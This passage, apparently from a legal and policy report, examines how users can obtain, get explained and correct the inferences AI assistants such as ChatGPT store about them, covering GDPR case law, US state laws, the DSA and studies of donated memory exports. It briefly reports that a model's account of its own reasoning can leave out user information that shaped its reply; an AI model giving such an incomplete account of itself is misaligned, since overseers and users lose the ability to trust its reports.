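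This ruling is unlikely to block Hanna's request, because she has used ChatGPT for months and wants to know what it has inferred about her. Researchers who ask hundreds of volunteers to request their data should also be safe if they aim to find out how a provider treats its users. But a provider might point to the number of near-identical requests as a sign of abuse, and the volunteers would then have to wait for a regulator or court to decide.

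Under Britain's version of the GDPR, an organisation has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. In *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), the British regulator, the ICO, applied this standard to requests written with AI. Such requests are valid, and organisations must treat them like any others. But the ICO warns that they may focus on "information of limited value, such as metadata", or on material that a reasonable search would not usually cover.

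That description suits an office searching thousands of old emails for someone's name. It fits an AI assistant less well, because the assistant's metadata may include the inferences a user is looking for, such as the conversation ratings in Willison's printout. A British user would do better to ask specifically for predicted age, stored scores and conversation ratings than for "all metadata".

### Proposed changes to European law

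The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would make it easier to refuse an access request. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, controllers could refuse a request or charge for it if people abused their rights "for purposes other than protecting their data". Europe's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted the definition to depend on abusive intention.

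The wording matters because people often request their data for several reasons at once. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a report on a trade union institute's study of the proposal, that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A company could say that the drivers' real concern was their pay. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that controllers could also refuse a request because they presume the person already knows the information. OpenAI might then point to Hanna's memory summary, even though she was asking about what the summary left out.

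The Commission also wanted overly broad and undifferentiated requests to count as excessive. This would be a particular problem for anyone trying to find out what a provider has inferred about them. Hanna cannot ask for the entry about her pregnancy if she doesn't know it exists, so she has to ask for everything.

The member states' June draft dropped that idea and required the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, much as the CJEU had in *Brillen Rottler*. The draft's examples of abuse included offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit and making a request to adversely affect a judicial procedure. A company might try to use the second example against someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

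Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, although Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. He expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides can begin to negotiate. A draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the EU adopts a final text, Hanna can rely on the current law.

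### American laws that name inferences

Some American states have settled by statute whether inferences count as personal information, a question European lawyers have had to work out from court cases. California's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. Californians have a right to know the specific pieces of personal information a business has collected about them.

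The word "collected" left some doubt about whether the right covers inferences that a business generates itself. In Opinion 20-303, published in March 2022, California's Attorney General concluded that it does, even if the inferences are based on public records that the business would not have to disclose. The business can keep its algorithm secret, but it must disclose the inference unless it can show that a legal exception applies. The opinion does not bind the courts, though they usually give such opinions considerable weight.

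California's definition covers an inference only if the business uses it to create a profile. The Attorney General's opinion gives the example of a company that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, an inference that might not qualify. A synthesised memory that a user is probably pregnant would almost certainly qualify, since its purpose is to describe her for later use. A guess that was not kept after one reply would be as hard to obtain as in Europe, because the opinion concerns inferences that a business holds.

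California has also gone further than the EU on model weights. Since January 2025, its statute has recognised that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. This weakens the argument that weights are only numbers, but does not make it easier to find a particular person in them.

Connecticut added inferences to its right of access on 1 July 2026. Residents can obtain their personal data, "including any inferences" a company has derived from that data, and can ask whether the company uses their data for profiling in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right covers an inference even if the company never used it to create a profile. A company can refuse access that would reveal a trade secret, so companies may argue that an inference is itself a trade secret.

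These laws are clearer than the GDPR about what people can see, but they give people less power to enforce access. If a request is refused, a Californian can complain to the state's Attorney General or privacy agency, and a Connecticut resident to that state's Attorney General. Neither can sue for the data under these statutes, whereas Schrems sued for his in Austria.

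## What data exports and access requests have returned in practice

Hanna can get a copy of her ChatGPT data without a formal access request by selecting "Export" in her settings. OpenAI should send her a link to a ZIP file within seven days. The file may contain less than OpenAI would have to provide in response to a formal request. Researchers know more about these files than about replies to formal requests, because well over a thousand people have donated their exports.

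### Memories in donated ChatGPT files

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the files of 80 ChatGPT users who had each held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. They had requested their data under the GDPR, but about a third lived in the United States, so the files probably came from the ordinary export tool.

The researchers reconstructed the memories from each person's chat history. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it sends the text to an internal tool named "bio", which returns "model set context updated". Both messages stay in the conversation file. The researchers searched for the tool's response, then traced back to the memory and the user's message just before it. They recovered 2,050 memories from 65 people and found none for the other 15.

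This method recovers a log of what ChatGPT wrote, which may differ from what its memory now contains. A note that Hanna deleted from her settings would probably still be in the log. If she deleted the chat instead, the note would disappear from the log, but ChatGPT might still be using it. Dreaming would probably leave no trace in the log, since it does not run inside a conversation.

Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had written 96 per cent of the notes without being asked. They counted a note as requested only if the user's message contained a term such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory", and 84 notes met that test. The terms they list are in English, and more than 60 per cent of the participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed requests in languages such as German or Italian. But even if it missed half the requests, ChatGPT would still have written more than 90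 per cent of the notes without being asked.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, label what the notes contained. It labelled 28 per cent of the notes as containing personal data as defined by the GDPR, and 7 per cent as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to, but 35 per cent of the participants had a note about health.

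These legal labels are unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 notes themselves and agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74 per cent of the time. If these were yes-or-no judgements and the sample resembled the full set, answering "no" every time would have matched GPT-4o about 82 per cent of the time. The 28 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the law. "User is learning Python" is personal data when OpenAI stores it under a person's account, so nearly all 2,050 notes should count as personal data. The figure is better understood as GPT-4o's estimate of the share of notes that contain details such as a name or an employer.

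GPT-4o was more reliable at recognising psychological content, and its labels matched the researchers' 93 per cent of the time. It found such content in 52 per cent of the notes. One example in the paper describes a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. But 73 per cent of the psychological notes recorded desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14 per cent recorded emotions.

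### How many notes were inferences

Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure measures the share of words in a memory that also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 per cent. Shared words are weak evidence that a memory is faithful. If someone once asked whether pregnant women can eat Brie, the incorrect memory "user is pregnant" would score well.

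A second test is more informative. GPT-4o read each note alongside the user's history and judged how well the history supported it:

| Support for the note | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some ratings were too low because ChatGPT had taken the information from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not access. The researchers checked 50 ratings by hand and agreed with about 94 per cent of them.

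By this measure, roughly 290 of the notes were reasonable inferences and another 185 had little or no support. Exports can therefore include conclusions that ChatGPT draws about its users. But GPT-4o judged only whether a note followed from the chats, not whether it was true. It might well have rated "is probably pregnant" as a logical inference from Hanna's questions about soft cheese and folic acid.

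### A larger and milder picture

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined a much larger collection of about 1,200 donated exports. He found 12,112 distinct memories belonging to 766 people and had GPT-5 label them. The work took a few hours and cost less than $10. He calls it a first pass, and he looked at some of the results himself but did not measure how often people agreed with the labels.

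Garimella found that about 65 per cent of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person worked, such as wanting concise replies. But 84 memories from 46 people concerned matters such as addiction, domestic violence or a mental-health crisis. He also found 23 medical records, some listing drugs with exact doses, and two working credentials that users had pasted in while asking for help.

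Garimella found more information about other people than expected. In 703 memories, or 5.8 per cent of the total, ChatGPT had recorded identifying information about someone other than the user, such as a child's name and age or a spouse's employer. These memories belonged to 205 users, more than a quarter of the users in the study.

Hanna's sister could be in the same position if ChatGPT had saved a note about her pregnancy. Garimella writes that such people cannot request deletion. The GDPR gives the sister rights over her own data, but to use them she would first have to suspect that the note existed. OpenAI would then have to find it under Hanna's account, possibly without a name to search for.

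The two studies look further apart than they are:

| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| People with memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of about 1,200 |
| Memories per person | 32 | 16 |
| Labelling model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Memories containing names | About 11% | 14.6% |
| Memories the user requested | 4% | 0.6% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the categories. "User is learning intermediate Mandarin" is mundane for Garimella, but Dash and colleagues could count it as psychological because it reveals a goal. A memory can be both, so 65 per cent mundane and 52 per cent psychological are compatible. On names, where the two studies counted much the same thing, their results are close. (The 11 per cent is calculated from the shares that Dash and colleagues published.)

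The samples also differed. Dash and colleagues accepted only fairly heavy users, mostly in Europe and the United States, while Garimella's donors included people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. The gap in requested memories may come from the methods. Dash and colleagues searched the user's message for a request, whereas GPT-5 seems to have relied mainly on the memory itself, which would rarely show whether anyone had asked for it.

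Garimella also had GPT-5 label each memory as stated or inferred, but he published no figure. The estimate of how many memories are inferred therefore comes from the smaller study alone.

### What the providers include

OpenAI is vague about what its export contains. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* lists "your chat history and other relevant account data", along with a viewer that explains the files, but does not mention saved memories, the memory summary, ad topics or the age label. For university accounts, OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* is a little more specific, listing conversation files, files used in the chats, and account and conversation metadata. "Metadata" could cover an age label or a conversation rating, but it could also mean little more than dates and account numbers.

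Anthropic makes a firmer promise in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which states that exports include all memory data. This matters most when a user has deleted a chat, because Claude can keep a memory that came from it. According to *Export your Claude data*, exports omit some things, including the original files a person uploaded and the saved Personal Finance dashboard.

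The table shows what the two companies' help pages indicate.

| Item | ChatGPT export | Claude export |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | Included | Included |
| Uploaded files | Included | Originals left out |
| Saved memories | Not mentioned, but the chats contain traces | Included |
| Synthesised memory or summary | Not mentioned | Included, if the account has one |
| Ad topics | Not mentioned, but visible in settings | Claude has no ads |
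| Age label | Not mentioned, but visible in settings | Not mentioned |
| Internal scores | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An item marked "not mentioned" may still be in the export. For example, OpenAI's help page doesn't mention the "bio" messages, but researchers recovered thousands of memories from them.

Google lets people download their Gemini activity through Takeout, the export tool it also uses for other products. They can include their Gems, which are customised versions of Gemini. It is unclear whether the download contains Gemini's newer memory summary.

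Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, from an unofficial project that documents export formats, lists a file called memories.json in a real Claude export from February 2026. The Local Stack's blog post *I Asked an AI Chatbot for My Data* quotes such a file, in which Claude described the blogger as being at "a significant life transition point". He reports that his ChatGPT export contained chats, voice recordings and account details, but no comparable profile. He wrote the post with an AI's help and describes only his own accounts, so the post is little more than a reason to look for a profile in other people's exports. Anthropic has also redesigned Claude's memory since February.

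### How complete other companies' answers were

Researchers have examined the exports of older online services more closely. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) compares what two long-standing users received from seven large services in November 2018 and November 2023. None of the services met all the requirements the researchers assessed. Microsoft did worst. It returned only one usable response, which lacked even the registration data.

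Comparing exports over time revealed omissions that users could not have detected from their 2018 exports alone. Amazon's 2023 response contained 44 new files with old data, including a Prime Video viewing history from 2014. Amazon must already have held that history in 2018, so its earlier response was incomplete. Pöhn and Gruschka reached the same conclusion about Apple.

Some of the exports revealed inferences. LinkedIn's included a gender and a date of birth that the users had not explicitly provided. Amazon's shopping profiles contained the words "female" and "shoes" for both users, one of whom was a man. An export can let someone catch a wrong inference if the company includes it.

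Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, directly measured how complete platforms' data exports were. In late 2024 they ran nearly thirty sessions each on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, in which automated accounts watched short videos and liked some at random. Software logged this activity, and the researchers compared the log with each platform's export. TikTok's export contained every video and like, and YouTube's contained 99.5 per cent of the logged activity. Instagram's left out videos watched in its reels feed, although it included the accounts' likes on those videos.

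Real users' exports were less consistent. Some TikTok users received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, even when they were in the same country and had used TikTok for at least 450 days.

TikTok's perfect score covers only viewing and likes. Karnam and colleagues knew which videos their accounts had watched, but nobody outside TikTok knew what the company had inferred from that viewing. The TikTok and Instagram exports listed inferred interests, but there was no way to tell whether the lists were complete. YouTube's exports listed no inferred interests. None of the three platforms' exports included the reason a user had seen a particular ad.

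No one seems to have published a comparable audit of an AI assistant's export. Researchers could use the same design to check whether the file contains every chat and saved note, but they would face the same difficulty with inferences.

Formal requests have also often produced poor answers. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) reviewed 121 access requests connected with the campaign group's cases since 2018. About 20 received a satisfactory reply, 65 an incomplete one and 36 none. The advertising broker Xandr, a Microsoft subsidiary, reported that it granted no access or erasure requests in 2022.

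These figures probably exaggerate how often companies fail, because noyb tends to take cases where something has gone wrong. noyb also published them to oppose the proposed limits on access requests. It argues that people without lawyers would fare worse. That is plausible for difficult requests, but noyb's cases are weak evidence about the many routine ones that never reach a campaign group.

### Complaints about OpenAI's answers

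In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian regulator, alleging that ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about a person and that the person could not find out what data the system processed about them. Fortune (2024) reported that Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish cybersecurity researcher, had brought a similar complaint the year before.

According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI answered the access request in June 2024, but the answer still seemed incomplete. The Austrian regulator decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The complaint was still pending in late 2025.

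"Incomplete" is noyb's assessment, which no regulator had confirmed by then. The complaint also concerns what the model can generate about a person, which raises the disputed question of whether a model's weights contain personal data. It therefore provides little evidence of how OpenAI would respond if Hanna asked for text stored under her own account.

Regulators can order a fuller answer, but it may come too late to be useful. noyb's *YouTube ordered to honour user’s right of access* describes how the Austrian regulator, after more than five years, told Google to answer a user's request in full. Google had argued that the request was not precise enough, although the user had listed the data he wanted.

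### What Hanna can learn from her own export

If Hanna finds the words "is probably pregnant" in a "bio" message, she has strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote this about her, and the surrounding chat will probably show why. She would still need to check her settings to see whether the note exists, but she would not know whether it had affected any answers.

If the file contains no such words, she can't tell why from the export. ChatGPT may never have drawn the conclusion, or it may have saved the note in a chat she has since deleted. Dreaming may have written it into a synthesised memory that the export leaves out. The model may also have made the guess while answering and stored nothing.

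A user can prove that her export is incomplete only if she has another record to compare it with. For example, her settings might show the label "under 18" when the ZIP file doesn't contain it. She could also keep this export, request another in a year, and check whether the second includes older data that the first left out. OpenAI tells people with an incomplete export to contact its support team and describe what is missing, but they can't describe an inference they have never seen.

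A formal access request is the better next step. Hanna can ask for all her personal data and name the items OpenAI does not mention on its export page: the synthesised memory, her predicted age and any score behind it, ad topics and conversation ratings. If OpenAI replies in writing that it holds no such data, she has a specific statement that a regulator can investigate.

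## The right to an explanation of profiling, and when it applies

Suppose OpenAI answers Hanna's access request and sends her the label "under 18" with a score of 55 per cent. She knows what OpenAI predicted, but not why its model classified a 34-year-old teacher as a teenager. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it is much less clear whether that right covers what an AI assistant does with its inferences.

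### Which decisions a provider must explain

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR contain the same clause on automated decisions. It requires a controller to say whether it makes automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)" and, "at least in those cases", to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences for the person. The controller must provide this information without being asked under Articles 13 and 14, and on request under Article 15.

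Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The GDPR forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When a controller relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

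The rules are stricter for sensitive data. If OpenAI made such a decision because its system had inferred that Hanna was pregnant, it would need her explicit consent or a law that served a substantial public interest.

The phrase "at least in those cases" has two readings. On the narrow reading, a controller has to explain only Article 22 decisions, and "at least" leaves it free to explain more. On the broad reading, a controller has to explain those decisions and may also have to explain other profiling if people could not otherwise understand how it uses their data.

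Recital 63 and the GDPR's general principle of transparency both support the broad reading. The recital says people should be able to learn the logic of "any automatic personal data processing". But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and if controllers had to explain all profiling, there would be little reason for the clause to mention Article 22.

The narrow reading also fits better with the Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. The Court reasoned that people could not demand this information from a credit agency that made no automated decision. The broad reading remains arguable because the Court was not deciding what "at least" means.

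The Article 29 Working Party took a middle position in its 2017 draft guidelines. According to the IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, the Working Party called explaining the logic "good practice" even where Article 22 does not apply. A company can decline to follow good practice, so Hanna would have a stronger claim to an explanation if she could show that OpenAI had made an Article 22 decision about her.

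### When a score is itself a decision

A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

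If that argument had succeeded, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because only the lender would have made a decision, and it would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court of Justice avoided this gap by holding that producing a score is a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

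The companies behind an AI assistant can divide their work similarly. If Persona estimated Hanna's age from a selfie and OpenAI almost always followed the estimate, the estimate might itself count as a decision. Hanna would still have to show that the consequences for her were significant.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice settled much of what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

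The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind CK's score, and the agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score.

The ruling became final, but CK still received no better explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had met its duty, although the agency had disclosed nothing new. CK challenged the city's decision in a Viennese court. That court now had to work out exactly what the agency owed her, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

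- the personal data the agency had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given CK for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that this information was true, so the agency would have to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion on the case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) reported that the expert had asked for at least 25 comparable cases that were not anonymised.

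The Viennese court wanted such a check because it suspected that the agency had not shown CK the profile it had used. The information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. The court warned that if people could not verify an explanation, companies could give them a false one and the right would be useless. Users of an AI assistant face the same difficulty when its memory page displays one profile and the assistant uses another.

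### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of the result it had produced. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", clearly and concisely enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, but a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

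The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. She might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

This kind of explanation suits language models better than the expert's list does. Nobody could write Hanna a readable formula that derives ChatGPT's reply from her messages. But if ChatGPT had warned her about soft cheese, OpenAI could delete "is probably pregnant" from the model's context, run the model several times and report how often the warning disappeared.

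The explanation has to describe what actually happened, so OpenAI could not just pass on ChatGPT's account of its own reasoning. A model's account can leave out information about the user that affected its response, as Zhong and colleagues found with Claude.

The Court of Justice held that CK could use the ordinary right of access to check her data and to obtain the profile the agency had actually made for the operator. If that profile differed from the one she had seen, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real result. This allowed less verification than the expert wanted.

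Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter test, under which people would receive enough information to verify the explanation and confirm an objective link between the company's criteria and the result. He did not think they needed the algorithm itself, but he suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help. The Court did not adopt his test, so although CK is entitled to a true explanation, CK may be unable to tell it from a plausible false one.

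A regulator or court may be better placed to check a company's explanation. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when it would endanger a business secret. Even if Hanna never saw the design of OpenAI's age-prediction model, a regulator could examine it and compare it with what OpenAI had told her.

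### An answer adapted to a guess

CK and OQ had each lost a contract, but it is less clear whether an assistant makes a decision when it adapts an answer to an inferred trait. Suppose ChatGPT infers that Hanna is pregnant, adopts a more reassuring tone and tells her to avoid Roquefort. No human at OpenAI takes part, so the process is solely automated, but Hanna would still have to show that the reply was a decision and that it affected her significantly.

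The SCHUFA judgment helps Hanna somewhat, because the Court of Justice said that "decision" is a broad term that can include acts affecting people in many ways. An answer can also have serious effects. If ChatGPT discouraged Hanna from taking a medicine she needed, on the grounds that it was unsafe in pregnancy, she could suffer more than someone who had lost a phone contract. Small adjustments might also add up, for example if ChatGPT gave a user more cautious career advice for years because it had misjudged her education.

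But in SCHUFA, the lender relied on another company's score to make a decision that OQ could not overrule. Hanna makes the final choice herself, and she can ignore the advice, correct the mistake or ask her doctor. Treating every tailored answer as a decision would also create a practical problem, because Article 22 restricts decisions as well as requiring explanations. OpenAI would need a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify each answer, and it could not rely on a contract alone if the answer was based on Hanna's health.

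A court would probably find that the tone of a reply and a warning about cheese fall below the threshold. The medicine example is closer to it. If that example did qualify, the right to an explanation could cover more than the right to a copy, because OpenAI would have to explain how the model reached its answer even if the guess existed only in the model's activations. However, OpenAI might only be able to offer a reconstruction.

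### An ad chosen from past chats

OpenAI does not yet personalise Hanna's ads, but suppose it did and ChatGPT showed her an ad for prenatal vitamins because of her old questions about folic acid. According to Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party publishes guidelines on automated individual decision making*, under the 2017 draft guidelines targeted ads often have no significant effect, but they could have one depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects, how the ad reaches them and whether they are vulnerable. The draft's example was someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees ads for online gambling.

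Some ads in an assistant could meet this test. A user who told ChatGPT about her debts might see ads for expensive loans beside its advice on paying off those debts. She might not expect OpenAI to use that conversation for advertising, and she would be vulnerable in the way the Working Party described. Profiling could also affect prices. According to another summary on Mondaq, automated pricing could have a significant effect if very high prices kept someone from buying a product or service.

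An ordinary vitamin ad is different, because Hanna can ignore it or turn off personalisation without losing anything. She might be upset that an advertiser seemed to think she was pregnant, but a court would probably require a more serious effect.

Even users with a stronger case may find it hard to prove, because whether an ad meets the test depends partly on how intrusive the profiling was, and they may need the explanation to find that out. They can ask OpenAI whether it makes Article 22 decisions about them, but OpenAI would answer according to its own view of where the threshold is.

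### An adult treated as a minor

OpenAI's under-18 label looks more like a credit score than the other two examples do. A model assigns the account to a category, which changes how the whole service treats the user. Hanna has to prove her age to overrule the label. The label might harm a novelist more than a maths teacher, because the teen version could stop the novelist from working on violent or sexual scenes in a book, even if she subscribed to ChatGPT to write it.

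OpenAI could reply that she can still use ChatGPT for almost everything else and can lift the restrictions by verifying her age. It could add that the restrictions protect children, and that losing some role play and graphic content is much less serious than being unable to borrow money or get a phone.

The age label has the best chance of the three, but the result may depend on the user. The novelist could show a real effect on her work, while Hanna would struggle to show that it made much difference to her lessons.

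A court might also worry about treating the label as an Article 22 decision, because OpenAI would then need one of the permitted justifications for it. Recital 71 adds that such a measure "should not concern a child", which would be a problem for a system designed to find children. The recital was probably meant to protect children from harmful decisions, so using it against a safeguard would be odd. Still, a judge who wanted to avoid the problem could hold that the label's effects were not significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

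If Hanna did win, OpenAI's public list of signals would not be a sufficient explanation, because it does not show why the model reached this result for her. A better explanation might be that her late-afternoon use and her questions about quadratic equations had counted most, and that the model would have classified her as an adult if her account had been a year older. OpenAI might object that teenagers could use these details to fool the system. A regulator could then decide how much OpenAI has to disclose.

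### What providers must say about profiling in general

A provider that profiles people without making an Article 22 decision must still tell them why it processes their data. According to the Working Party's guidelines, it must also explain clearly and simply how the profiling works. A general description in a privacy policy may satisfy much of this. Hanna could learn that ChatGPT uses past chats to personalise its answers, but not why it gave her a particular answer.

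The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment may help Hanna get a more specific answer than "your conversations". The Court of Justice cited an earlier ruling that personal data generated by the controller itself fall under Article 14, which covers data that the controller did not obtain from the person. This weakens OpenAI's argument that it need not disclose the source of an inference drawn from Hanna's own chats. If ChatGPT generated the conclusion that she was pregnant, she could argue that it did not come from her and that Article 15 entitles her to any available information about its source. "Your conversations" would then be too vague an answer if OpenAI had recorded which chat or email led to the conclusion.

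### Ads and recommendations under the Digital Services Act

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (DSA), which regulates online services such as social networks and search engines, has transparency rules that apply even when no significant decision has been made about anyone. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

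The two rules that would help Hanna most may not apply, because they refer to "online platforms" and do not mention search engines. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 26 requires online platforms to give users meaningful information, directly from the ad, about the main parameters that determined who would see it. It also forbids ads based on profiling with sensitive data, which would rule out using an inferred pregnancy to sell Hanna vitamins. Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others.

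ChatGPT may be partly a platform. Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that it was a hybrid. They pointed to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build and can share publicly. These resemble the user content on other platforms. Private prompts do not meet the definition of a platform's public content, because ChatGPT does not make them available to the public. On this view, Articles 26 and 27 could cover public custom GPTs, but would be harder to apply to an ad beside Hanna's private chat about folic acid.

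The European Commission also calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated it only as a search engine. OpenAI can therefore reasonably argue that Article 26 does not require its "About this ad" explanations.

Some of the additional duties clearly apply to very large search engines, including the duty in Article 38 of the *Digital Services Act* to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. This could cover how ChatGPT selects and orders web sources, but it is less clear that written advice counts as a recommendation. An option to turn off memory might satisfy the rule, although the model could still infer a pregnancy from the question Hanna had just typed.

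Article 39 requires a public, searchable archive of ads that shows whether each ad was aimed at particular groups and, if so, the main parameters used. Hanna could look up the vitamin ad and learn that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in baby products. But she could not find out whether OpenAI had placed her in that group, because the archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the ad. She would learn even less if the advertiser had let an AI system choose the audience, as Meta's advertisers can.

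Regulators can demand more than users can. Under Article 40, the Commission and the Irish regulator responsible for ChatGPT can require OpenAI to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. They can do this to check whether OpenAI is complying with the Act, without first showing that anyone was significantly affected.

It is uncertain how far their powers extend to ordinary conversations. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats do not search the web. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, it could ask how ChatGPT's memory shapes its answers.

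### Newer rights in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act, California and Minnesota have each added a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person can learn | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted |
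| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The logic of the technology, the outcome and how the business used the output | 1 January 2027 |
| Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act | Profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as on loans, housing, insurance or jobs | The reason for the result, the data used and, if feasible, what could have led to a different result | 31 July 2025 |

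Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a human makes with the help of an AI system. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation. But the right covers only systems in listed areas, such as hiring, education and credit, so Hanna could not use it to ask why ChatGPT had warned her about cheese. If a private school used an AI system to rank applicants for a teaching job and rejected her, she could ask the school what part the system had played.

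The date in the table is uncertain because in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those rules, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so a delay could also postpone the right in practice.

California's rules exclude advertising, so they would not help someone find out why ChatGPT had shown her an ad. They are also unlikely to cover the tone of an answer or the under-18 label, since neither determines whether a person gets a loan, a home, a job, a place at school or medical care. A business can leave its trade secrets out of the explanation.

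Minnesota's law lets people question the result of profiling even if a human made the final decision. If a landlord rejected a tenant because screening software had rated her a risk, she could ask the company responsible for the decision why it had reached that result and what she might do to get a different one next time. If the software had relied on inaccurate data, she could have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

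## Correcting, objecting to and deleting an inference

Suppose OpenAI answers Hanna's access request and she finds two sentences in ChatGPT's memory, "is probably pregnant" and "is likely to be depressed". ChatGPT based the guess about depression on a few late-night chats in which she complained of sleeping badly. Under the GDPR, she can ask OpenAI to correct personal data, erase them or stop using them. She can easily show that she isn't pregnant. Disproving that she is *likely* to be depressed is much harder, because that could be a fair reading of her chats even if she is well.

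### What the three rights cover

Article 16 lets Hanna have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. She can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of her own. Article 5 requires OpenAI to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, even if she never asks.

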